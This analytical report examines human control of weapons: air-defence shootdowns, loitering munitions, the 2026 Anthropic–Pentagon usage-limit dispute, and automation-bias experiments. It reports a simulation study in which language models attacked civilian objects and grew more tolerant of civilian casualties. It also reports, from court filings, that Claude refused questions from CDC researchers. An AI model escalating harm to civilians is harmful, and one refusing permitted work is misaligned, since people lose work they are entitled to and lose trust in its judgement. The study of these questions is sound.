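Patriot batteries shot down an American F-18 on 2 April. Bode and Watts give less detail about how the Patriot crew decided to fire, but they quote a reporter who accompanied Patriot units and described screens that showed friendly aircraft as ballistic missiles, along with missiles that did not exist. The two incidents, out of 11 Patriot engagements in the operation, killed three airmen. The friend-or-foe equipment had performed poorly in many earlier exercises, so the Army had known about part of the problem before the war.

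The evidence that automation was to blame is much weaker for Malaysia Airlines Flight 17. A Russian-made Buk missile destroyed the airliner over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people aboard. A Buk battery normally includes a command vehicle and a separate radar vehicle, but investigators' documents indicate that this launcher was operating alone. Its crew probably saw little more than an object at 33,000 feet and may have mistaken it for a military transport plane. Nobody has established which operating mode they used. Older versions of the Buk were suspected to be poor at recognising civil aircraft because they were designed for a war against NATO. The clearest failure was using the launcher without the equipment and civil flight data that could have identified the plane.

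Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 left Tehran on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran had attacked bases housing American troops. Two missiles from a Tor-M1, a short-range, vehicle-mounted system, brought it down and killed all 176 people aboard. Iranian commanders had warned crews to expect cruise missiles. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar and tried to obtain authorisation, but could not get through.

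According to Iran, the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile. If so, the Tor-M1 was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classified it as one. Automation may have contributed little beyond making the operator expect to have only a short time to act. *Command and Control Failures*, an analysis of Iran's official account, points to a communication failure. Iran's military coordination centre had access to civilian radar data and flight information for Flight 752, which the operator could have used to identify the aircraft.

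The five accounts support the claim that a person can decide to fire a weapon and still lack the means to decide well. None establishes that a weapon fired without any human decision. Design is an important reason why the means were lacking in the Tornado case and, to a lesser extent, in that of the Iranian airliner. *Machine Failing* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the Vincennes and the Patriot, and argues that choices by contractors and senior procurement officials "set end-users up to fail". The same conclusion would be hard to justify for MH17, where a crew appears to have used a launcher without the rest of its battery.

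### Loitering munitions and unused capacities

Loitering munitions search for targets, whereas air defence batteries usually wait for something to approach. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) catalogued 24 types, which at least 16 states had acquired. Manufacturers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop. The operator watches a video feed, authorises the strike and can call it off if conditions change. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars, is an important exception. Many specialists regard it as an autonomous weapon, though it remains unclear whether any armed force has used it as one.

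The design creates a gap between launch and strike. Bode reports that a selection of munitions for use against people could stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and had ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. If the range is treated as the radius of a circle, a strike might occur anywhere within about 79 square kilometres at the shortest range and about 7,850 at the longest. The operator may not know at launch which object in that area the munition will hit.

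Requiring human approval just before the strike can close much of this gap. If the operator sees a clear picture of the target and has time to study it, the six hours beforehand matter little and may even help, because the munition can wait for civilians to leave. The danger is greater if the operator has grown used to accepting the software's suggestions, or if the munition can strike without that approval.

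Many of the loitering munitions seem able to attack without human approval. Their makers describe a person who approves each strike but also allude to this potential. Bode expects warring parties to eventually use a capacity they have. The Patriot's history gives her some support, since the United States used its automatic mode in both Gulf wars when ballistic missiles seemed to make it necessary. Jamming could create similar pressure to let loitering munitions attack without approval, because one that needs approval is useless when the operator cannot reach it. Still, rules of engagement can keep the capacity switched off, and having it does not show that anyone has used it.

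The dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya shows how difficult it is to find out what role an operator plays. A UN panel reported that the drone had carried out unsupervised attacks in March 2020 and classed it as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Its manufacturer, STM, maintained that an operator performs every mission. STM's earlier publicity had described an autonomous mode, real-time image processing and deep learning, a form of AI that learns patterns from data. One article had also mentioned facial recognition.

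The publicity is good evidence of what STM wanted buyers to think the drone could do, but it does not show which mode soldiers selected in Libya. The company's denial does not show this either, because a designer's account of how people should use a weapon cannot establish how they did use it. Mission logs or the drone's recorded commands might settle the dispute. The Kargu-2 is also not typical of the 24 munitions, since Bode and Watts found references to AI only for this drone and the Russian Lancet-3.

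### Can limits set in advance be enough?

Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting, and Nathan Wood, a philosopher writing in 2025, are among those who think a person can control a weapon without supervising it at the last moment. On this view, people exercise control when they decide what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. For example, a commander exercises control by restricting a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for one hour. Asking an operator to confirm the attack in the last two seconds might add little control.

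There are practical reasons for this approach too. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence researchers Boardman and McNeish say that real-time supervision may be impossible or undesirable when an enemy cuts communications, a defensive weapon has to respond too quickly for a person to supervise it, or there are more systems than people can watch. They say prior control may then be the only feasible kind. Commanders can limit when and where a weapon operates and what it may do, and specify when it must abort. This makes planning very demanding, because the people who set the limits also have to anticipate the legal and moral problems that might arise.

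Even prominent opponents of autonomous weapons have accepted part of this argument. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty, said that systems such as the Phalanx seemed to remain within meaningful human control. It reasoned that they operate within tight parameters and in relatively controlled environments, target munitions rather than people, and give a human the chance to override them.

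Some defenders of automation argue that it can remove human error. The Vincennes is a good example for their case, because frightened crew members misreported an altitude that the computer displayed correctly. An automatic check of their reports against the radar might have prevented the mistake. But a fully automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner, since it could not tell an Airbus from a fighter. In the Tornado case, the error was in the software, and a better-informed crew might have caught it.

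Bode and Watts respond that control at the point of use is decisive and that limits set earlier cannot replace it. Their air defence cases do not fully prove this. The Patriot's classification criteria were limits that people had set in advance, and they failed because they were too broad for Iraq. This failure could mean that crews need more ability to question such criteria, or that engineers should have written better ones. The British inquiry's finding supports the second conclusion at least as well as the first.

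The stronger objection is that preset limits depend on the area staying roughly as it was when somebody set them. If civilian vehicles enter an apparently empty search area at random, on average once every ten hours, the chance that at least one enters within *t* hours is 1 − e^(−0.1*t*). That is about 2.5 per cent for a 15-minute flight and 45 per cent for a six-hour one. A larger area would usually raise the chance further. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, makes the same point without the numbers, noting that users of more mobile weapons may not know exactly where and when an attack will happen.

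The argument for preset limits is strong for a Phalanx on the open sea and for a brief, narrow search, but much weaker for a munition that searches near a town for hours. The limits have to be tight enough for the person who sets them to foresee what the weapon will encounter, and specifying a wide area and a long duration does not by itself ensure that.

### What evidence would decide between the views

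More accounts of accidents would do little to settle the dispute, because both sides can explain an accident afterwards. Researchers would need to know about all engagements, as well as near misses and cases where crews correctly held fire on airliners. They would also need to know which mode the crew had chosen, when a person last made a decision, and what that person could see.

A simulator could provide a more direct test. Crews would face the same mixture of missiles, friendly aircraft and civil flights under three designs. They would approve each engagement in the first, be able to veto engagements in the second, and set limits beforehand in the third, where the weapon would then act alone. Researchers would count wrongful attacks and missed threats separately, since a weapon that never fires makes no wrongful attacks but misses every threat. If last-minute vetoes stopped many errors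 that careful limits had let through, that would support Bode and Watts. If they stopped very few, or if crews vetoed real threats as often as false ones, the case for preset limits would be stronger.

Even that second result would be open to dispute, because a veto that proved useless might work with a better screen or ten more seconds. The test would therefore have to vary the operator's time and information as well as the formal role. It should also include events the planners had not foreseen, such as an airliner on an unusual route, because preset limits will seem to work well in any exercise that follows the plan.

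For loitering munitions, the most useful figure would be how often the scene changed between launch and strike in a way that would have altered the decision. Armed forces could measure this from recorded video, but outsiders cannot. Bode and Watts acknowledge that relying on public sources limits what they can say about the control that operators exercise in practice.

### Designs that strengthen agency

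Some modest design changes give operators more agency. After the destruction of the Iranian airliner, the US Navy began seven years of research, which led it to remove obvious sources of error from the Aegis displays. The makers of the Crotale, a French short-range air defence system, added an infrared camera. It lets the operator see whether a flying object is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone, which radar cannot show. Being able to call off a loitering munition also increases agency, provided that the connection works and the operator can still see the target.

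Boardman and McNeish describe six dimensions of human control, each of which a design can support more or less fully. The table's right-hand column lists possible features for an air defence system or a loitering munition.

| Dimension of control | A feature that would support it |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | The operator can hold fire, ask for more data or pick a target that the software ranked lower |
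| Ability to change the system's behaviour | A commander can shrink the search area during the mission, and a command to abort works until shortly before impact |
| Time to decide | A longer-range sensor gives earlier warning, or the weapon waits before attacking anything that might be an aircraft |
| Understanding of the situation | Civil flight data and a camera picture appear beside the radar track |
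| Understanding of the system | The screen shows which criteria an object met and which it only just met |
| Ability to predict behaviour | Crews can run the software on recorded civil air traffic before they deploy the weapon |

Such features conflict with one another because a camera picture, flight data and a list of criteria all take time to read. Specialists have doubted whether even the best crew under stress could handle the amount of data Aegis produced. An extra window on the screen may reduce agency if the operator has only eight seconds to decide. Buyers also need a way to find these conflicts early. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) favours certification that would subject design choices to review before the military awards a contract.

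The default deserves the most attention because it takes effect when every other feature has failed to reach the operator. A default based on location does not depend on the software labelling an object correctly. Over open sea, the weapon could fire unless somebody objected, while in a civil air corridor it would hold fire until somebody approved. A rule that let the weapon fire automatically at missiles but required approval for aircraft would not have required approval to fire at the Tornado, because the Patriot software had labelled the jet a missile.

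## How company rules and procurement contracts set limits on use

A default setting that stops a weapon from firing in a civil air corridor is useful only if nobody changes it. The supplier's rules on use, the buyer's requirements and the contract between them determine whether the buyer may change it and whether the supplier may object. Several makers of general-purpose AI models once used such rules to exclude military work. Most of the best-known makers have since loosened their rules, and in 2026 the US defence department tried to shut out a supplier that refused to give up its last two limits on use.

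### From company rule to shared expectation

Suppose an AI company's usage policy, the list of things customers agree not to do, forbids letting its model attack targets without human approval. This rule binds a military customer only if a contract includes it. The company may also add a technical safeguard, such as training the model to refuse certain requests. Buyers may reject the limit, but if they accept it and rival suppliers copy it, officials and engineers may come to expect it of any respectable product, at which point it has become a norm.

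Company rules and procurement contracts can fail to limit use in several ways. A company can change its own policy at any time. Negotiators can trade away a clause requiring human approval, or leave it so vague that a click counts as approval just as an hour's thought does. Safeguards are hard to maintain on a classified network where the company cannot see what users ask, and harder still once customers can download the model and run it themselves. If a company refuses a use, the buyer can also go elsewhere, and rivals may see the refusal as a chance to sell.

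A buyer needs only one willing supplier. If five companies make adequate models and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping a limit on use, independently of the others, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. With ten companies, it is about 35 per cent. In practice, companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. They might all keep the limit, or all drop it after seeing what happened to the first company that refused. One company's refusal can still matter if its model is much better than the alternatives or already part of the buyer's systems.

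### Project Maven and the rules that followed

The best-known staff protest concerned Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to pick out objects in drone video. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter saying that the company "should not be in the business of war". Google had defended the work as non-offensive because the software flagged images for people to review. In June it announced it would not renew the contract and published AI principles. In them it promised not to build weapons, other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people, or surveillance tools that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

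The protest changed what Google did, but Google's principles committed it to less than the letter asked for. Software that labels vehicles in a video does not obviously have injury as its main purpose, so Google could arguably have taken on similar work under its own rules. The Pentagon continued the work with other contractors.

OpenAI removed its explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, but still prohibited using its products to develop weapons or harm people. Meta also barred military uses of its Llama models, but in November 2024 it opened the models to American national security agencies and their contractors. Google deleted its list of forbidden applications in February 2025, and two of its executives wrote that democracies should lead in developing AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that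 defence contractors were meanwhile forming partnerships with prominent AI companies to build military applications on the companies' most advanced models.

These companies had written their own limits and could loosen them without anyone else's consent. The 2018 protest worked because Google needed its engineers, but it produced nothing that an outsider could enforce.

### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

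Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had put its limits into a contract. Its dispute with the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is also much better documented, because emails and draft clauses became evidence in court. The fullest account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that are mostly undisputed.

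American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for this work was looser than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these prohibitions technically or see the department's prompts. The government version of Claude included software that scored prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

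In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the US defence department discussed putting Claude on a department platform called GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract through which the department buys AI services.

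Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the limit on lethal autonomous warfare by telling the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct it, given how serious a mistake could be. For the limit on surveillance, the company argued instead that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to cover, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

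When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from defence work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin observes that the second threat implied the company was essential to national security, not a danger to it.

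Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave agencies such as the defence department six months to do so. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he signed the formal designation. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei and written the risk assessment, emailed him that "we are very close here".

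The terms that rival suppliers accepted are less clear. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. In a staff memo that the press later published, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". Hegseth said that other suppliers had no such concerns. Both had an interest in the dispute, Amodei as a competitor and Hegseth as a negotiator. The January instruction is better evidence, because any supplier that signed a new contract under it presumably accepted "any lawful use", whatever additional safeguards it negotiated.

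### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had not given the company a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the first law, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, did not apply to Anthropic. A supplier that openly refuses a contract term is not committing sabotage. Lin stressed that the department could still choose another supplier.

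The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took the other case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court declined in April to suspend the designation while the case proceeded, contrasting the limited financial harm to one company with the danger of judges managing how the department obtains AI during a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a system, so the majority did not need to find a hostile motive. The majority reasoned that Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could not access the model after delivery. It also concluded that the refused contract term,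 not Anthropic's public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence behind the ruling. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential operation would break its terms of use. Lin apparently describes the same two incidents, but they look like weaker evidence in her account. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to resolve the problem. In the other incident, an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a software supplier, and Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection. But the appeals judges asked only whether Hegseth's concern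 was reasonable, which is much easier to show than that it was correct.

The exclusion from defence contracts therefore remains in force, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had still not decided by 20 November, though Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expected it to grant the rehearing.

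On the same day, Michael told the broadcaster CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a web article that quotes the interview, also reports his complaint that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

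### Who should decide what is acceptable

Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, arguing for the government that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss a company's chief executive over its usage policy.

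The government also makes the practical argument that commanders who plan around a model have to know it will work when they need it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Michael accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto". He said its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. If so, this was a poor arrangement, because an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval.

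Anthropic responds that declining to sell something is not a veto. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. He based the weapons limit on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. Similarly, a missile maker that refused to approve its product for untested temperatures would not be taking over military decisions. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google.

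The argument from expertise supports the limit on weapons better than the limit on surveillance. The people who trained Claude may know before their customers do whether it can reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, because that is a technical question. Congress has a better claim than a company to decide whether surveillance law has fallen behind, since that question is mostly political, but a company can still decline to take part.

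The government's arguments justify finding another supplier, but they are a much weaker justification for punishing the one that refused. They are strongest when a product is so embedded that the buyer cannot replace it quickly. The six-month grace period suggests that this was at least partly true of Claude.

A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" as a contract term is also largely trusting its customer to decide what role people will keep. The main American rule on human judgement in autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is a policy that the defence department wrote and can revise.

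### What buyers control

Buyers can shape the human role more directly than suppliers can, because they set the requirements. If an army asks for software that proposes 100 targets a day, it will get a different product than if it asks for software that lets an officer trace each proposal to its sources.

A requirement has little effect unless the buyer tests for it before accepting the product. The defence department and its cloud providers tested every new Claude model with prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared the answers with earlier results and human responses. Anthropic did not run or supervise these tests. Lin noted that the department offered no evidence that the tests would miss vulnerabilities introduced by Anthropic.

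If a model refuses one request in a hundred, the chance that it answers 300 test prompts without a refusal is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that the model refuses fewer than 1 per cent of similar requests, but almost no evidence about refusals that occur once in 10,000 requests or about situations the testers did not think of. Katsas and Rao therefore had a point about unpredictability, but it applies to every supplier's models, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box".

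Tests of this kind also measure only the model's answers, not what officers do with them. To measure this, a buyer could plant known errors among the proposed targets and count how many the officers catch while working at their unit's expected speed.

Rights to logs determine who can later check how a system was used. The department held the prompts and Anthropic could not see them, so Anthropic had no independent way to find out whether anyone had broken the two limits. A contract could give an outside inspector limited access to the logs without revealing secret operations to the supplier.

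Control over updates matters for a similar reason. A Claude model does not change after delivery. To update it, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the department can test before deciding whether to install. This protects the buyer from unwelcome surprises, but officers who have learned where the old model tends to be wrong may still assume that the new one fails in the same places. Dorsey and colleagues recommend that armed forces use experience from operations to inform later requirements and tests, as aviation already does.

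### Integrators between two contracts

Claude reached the department through partners' platforms as well as directly from Anthropic. Integrators connect a model to a military's systems. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) is about their part in decisions to go to war, but the role is similar in targeting. They help to specify the system, fit it into existing procedures and keep it running. Developers and users may know little about each other, so integrators also have to explain the users' needs to the developers and the system's output to the users.

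Müller and colleagues think integrators escape attention because people tend to blame an accident on either a design fault or user error. One of their examples, from 1942, shows how the habits around a cipher can reveal information even when its mathematics is sound. Japanese signallers kept using the same codeword for each place, and American codebreakers suspected that "AF" meant Midway. The Americans broadcast a false report that the island was short of water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message saying that AF was short of water.

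One contract may bind an integrator to the supplier's usage policy while another binds it to the department's terms. If the department insists on "any lawful use" and the supplier forbids one of those uses, the integrator has promised something it has no right to deliver. The designation made integrators' position worse. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members were having to re-engineer products to keep defence contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors building on Claude face legal risk and disruption while the ruling stands.

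A firm that has had to remove one model from its products has good reason to choose a model with fewer conditions next time, whether or not it has an opinion about autonomous weapons. Limits on use could therefore disappear from military systems even if the suppliers that wrote them never changed them.

### Norms or bargaining positions

Companies have mostly treated their limits on use as negotiable. Google, OpenAI and Meta loosened theirs as they developed closer ties with military customers. Anthropic also gave up most of its restrictions in negotiation and, if Michael's account is right, was willing to discuss exceptions to the rest.

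The two limits that Anthropic kept look more like a norm within the company. Of the four signs that separate a norm from a habit, the clearest here is persistence at a cost, since Anthropic expected the government's measures to reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. However, a reputation for caution may help the company with other customers. Amodei also told the department that Claude was not yet good enough to take lethal decisions, not that a machine must never take them. A better model could remove his objection without any change of principle.

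There is little sign of a shared expectation across the industry. Some employees of rival companies defended Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. The trade associations that Lin quotes complained about cancelled contracts and arbitrary treatment, and a company could object to both while willingly accepting "any lawful use".

That term may be becoming the norm instead, though the evidence so far shows suppliers complying with it more than agreeing with it. Anthropic argues that the September ruling puts companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* also says the government could now use the law against other domestic suppliers whose restrictions interfere with operations. If the full court reversed the ruling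 and suppliers then began to ask for limits, that would suggest fear had kept them quiet. If they kept accepting the term without any threat, it would be reasonable to call it a norm.

The outcome might change very little for the officer looking at a marked house. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not restrict software that proposes targets to a person. An officer who approved a target from such software within seconds, without understanding why it was on the list, would not have broken either of Anthropic's limits. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to the CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites.

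## How working with AI changes individual judgement

An officer who once spent ten minutes on each software-generated target may come to approve them within seconds, even if the contract and the software's settings stay the same. After a few months, the officer has seen that the software is usually right, has a longer list to get through and is out of practice at finding targets without help. Psychologists have studied all of these changes, but mostly in students, doctors and members of the public. The main experiments with military participants used cadets with no experience of approving real strikes.

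### A thousand proposed targets

The number of wrong targets that pass human review can depend heavily on the reviewer. In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 60 of the mistakes leaves 40 on the list, while one who catches 10 leaves 90. Both reviewers comply with a rule that requires human approval, because they approved every target that remained.

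Lack of time can make a careful reviewer careless. If one officer has to review a list of 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift, each target gets 36 seconds. At five minutes per target, the review would take more than 83 hours, so the commander would need nine officers or a much shorter list.

Checking can also decline without time pressure, because each check takes effort and usually finds nothing wrong. In *The Development of Overtrust* (2021), participants imagined going on holiday and leaving their cat with a feeding robot. They could phone to check that the robot had fed the cat, but might miss a jungle trip if they did. The robot worked several times and then failed, so anyone who had stopped calling would not have known. The cat's owner would eventually find out, but a person reviewing military targets may not, because it can remain unclear who was inside a house after a strike.

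More reliable software can make the problem worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more errors of over-reliance when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a new version of the targeting software makes only 50 mistakes in 1,000 proposals, but the reviewer relaxes and catches just five of them. The remaining 45 wrong targets are more than the careful reviewer missed when using the worse software.

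Software can also start to give worse advice after a reviewer has learned to trust it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested three language models in 90 simulated crises. All three models attacked some civilian objects, and a measure of their tolerance for civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones. Newer models have since replaced the tested models, which chose actions themselves instead of advising a person. Still, a reviewer who judged them by their early choices would have trusted them too much later.

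### Automation bias, under-trust and the urge to act

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It also includes failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Under-trust, which psychologists usually call algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good reason to rely on it. A bias towards action is a preference for doing something over waiting, regardless of who or what suggested it.

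The table shows what an officer with each tendency would probably do when the evidence about a target is unclear.

| Tendency | Software proposes a strike | Software advises waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Approves it | Waits |
| Under-trust | Rejects it, even if the software is usually right | Disregards the advice and decides alone |
| Bias towards action | Approves it | Strikes anyway |

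If software only proposes targets, a record of approvals cannot show whether officers approved strikes because they deferred to the software (automation bias) or because they were already inclined to act (a bias towards action). An investigator would have to look at what officers do when the software advises against a strike. The difference matters because a warning about the software's error rate might correct automation bias but would do little for an officer who is impatient to act.

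Under-trust can be as harmful as over-trust. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes. They wrongly say that the ship's Aegis system had identified the aircraft as an airliner, but the crew did disregard the system's correct altitude reading. *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence of under-trust. In the study, 57 computer science students assessed recommendations about cyber threats and tended to disagree with those that came from AI.

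### Early experiments with civilians

The largest of the early experiments asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave each participant ten aircraft to identify, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds the participant then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomised whether the suggestion was correct and varied whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

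How often people switched answers after AI advice depended on their knowledge and experience of AI. The chance of switching was 20 per cent among those with the least, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. The differences are fairly small, though, and switching was not always a mistake, since some of the suggestions were correct. The figures therefore measure reliance on AI, which is automation bias only when it is excessive.

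*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) studied simulated decisions about lethal force. Participants saw eight images, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. After a robot gave its advice, they answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot's advice was random.

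In the first experiment, with 135 participants, people reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of the cases where the robot contradicted them. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent after the robot disagreed. In a second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed their identification in 67.3 per cent of such cases, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. The robot's appearance made little difference. People changed their minds 65.1 per cent of the time even with a plain machine that gave its answers in a text box.

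These participants were more reasonable than the word "overtrust" implies. They had barely seen the symbols, received no feedback and, in the second experiment, rated the robot as better at the task than they were. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time should usually defer to an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time. Their mistake was to assume, without any evidence, that the robot was competent, although it had said when introducing itself that it could be wrong. The experiment is much stronger evidence of this mistake than of people ignoring what they can plainly see.

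The study also offers no support for a bias towards action. Participants who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than those who had first identified enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues interpret as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. However, the participants were in no danger of being fired on if they waited.

### What happened with cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the aircraft task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared them with 702 civilians from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. These are percentages of all trials, including those in which the advice was correct. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate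 that cadets had about an 8 per cent chance of following wrong advice, and civilians about 18 per cent.

The cadets also paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5 per cent of trials when the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The description hardly affected the civilians, who switched in 11.7 and 11.4 per cent of trials respectively. The cadets' response is probably the most encouraging result in the study, because it suggests that they adjusted their trust to the evidence and were not merely stubborn.

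West Point teaches all its students about AI and military decisions. Kahn and colleagues think this training may explain the difference in automation bias between cadets and civilians, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, correctly identifying 77 per cent of aircraft in practice rounds against the civilians' 52 per cent, which is close to chance. The difference in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. But training may not be the cause, because West Point also selects its students, fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the civilians had taken part three years earlier.

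The study's finding on under-trust is harder to accept. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups under-trusted AI far more often than they over-trusted it. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and about 44 per cent of those rounds included AI advice. That would produce roughly 519 trials before any selection, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed, so there was nothing to change. If the researchers counted those as rejections of correct advice, the 44 per cent figure is very weak evidence of distrust. This problem does not affect the count of people who switched to a wrong answer.

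*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had spent three months in command-and-control exercises with an adviser. A 12-minute survey cannot show how working together for that long affects a person's judgement. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a person for 21. The cadets then had to choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. The adviser first recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

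Every cadet received advice, so the study cannot show how many would have changed their minds simply because someone asked them twice. Several cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, yet those advised by the robot changed their answers about as often as those advised by a person. What people say about trusting machines may therefore be a poor guide to how much machines influence them. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with the answer they had started with, but only after hearing the opposite advice, which an officer who works with a single system may never hear.

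### How skills decline

Even experienced professionals can trust AI when they shouldn't, as an experiment in medicine shows. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists classified 50 mammograms using suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Experience greatly reduced the errors, but the very experienced radiologists still got more than half of those cases wrong.

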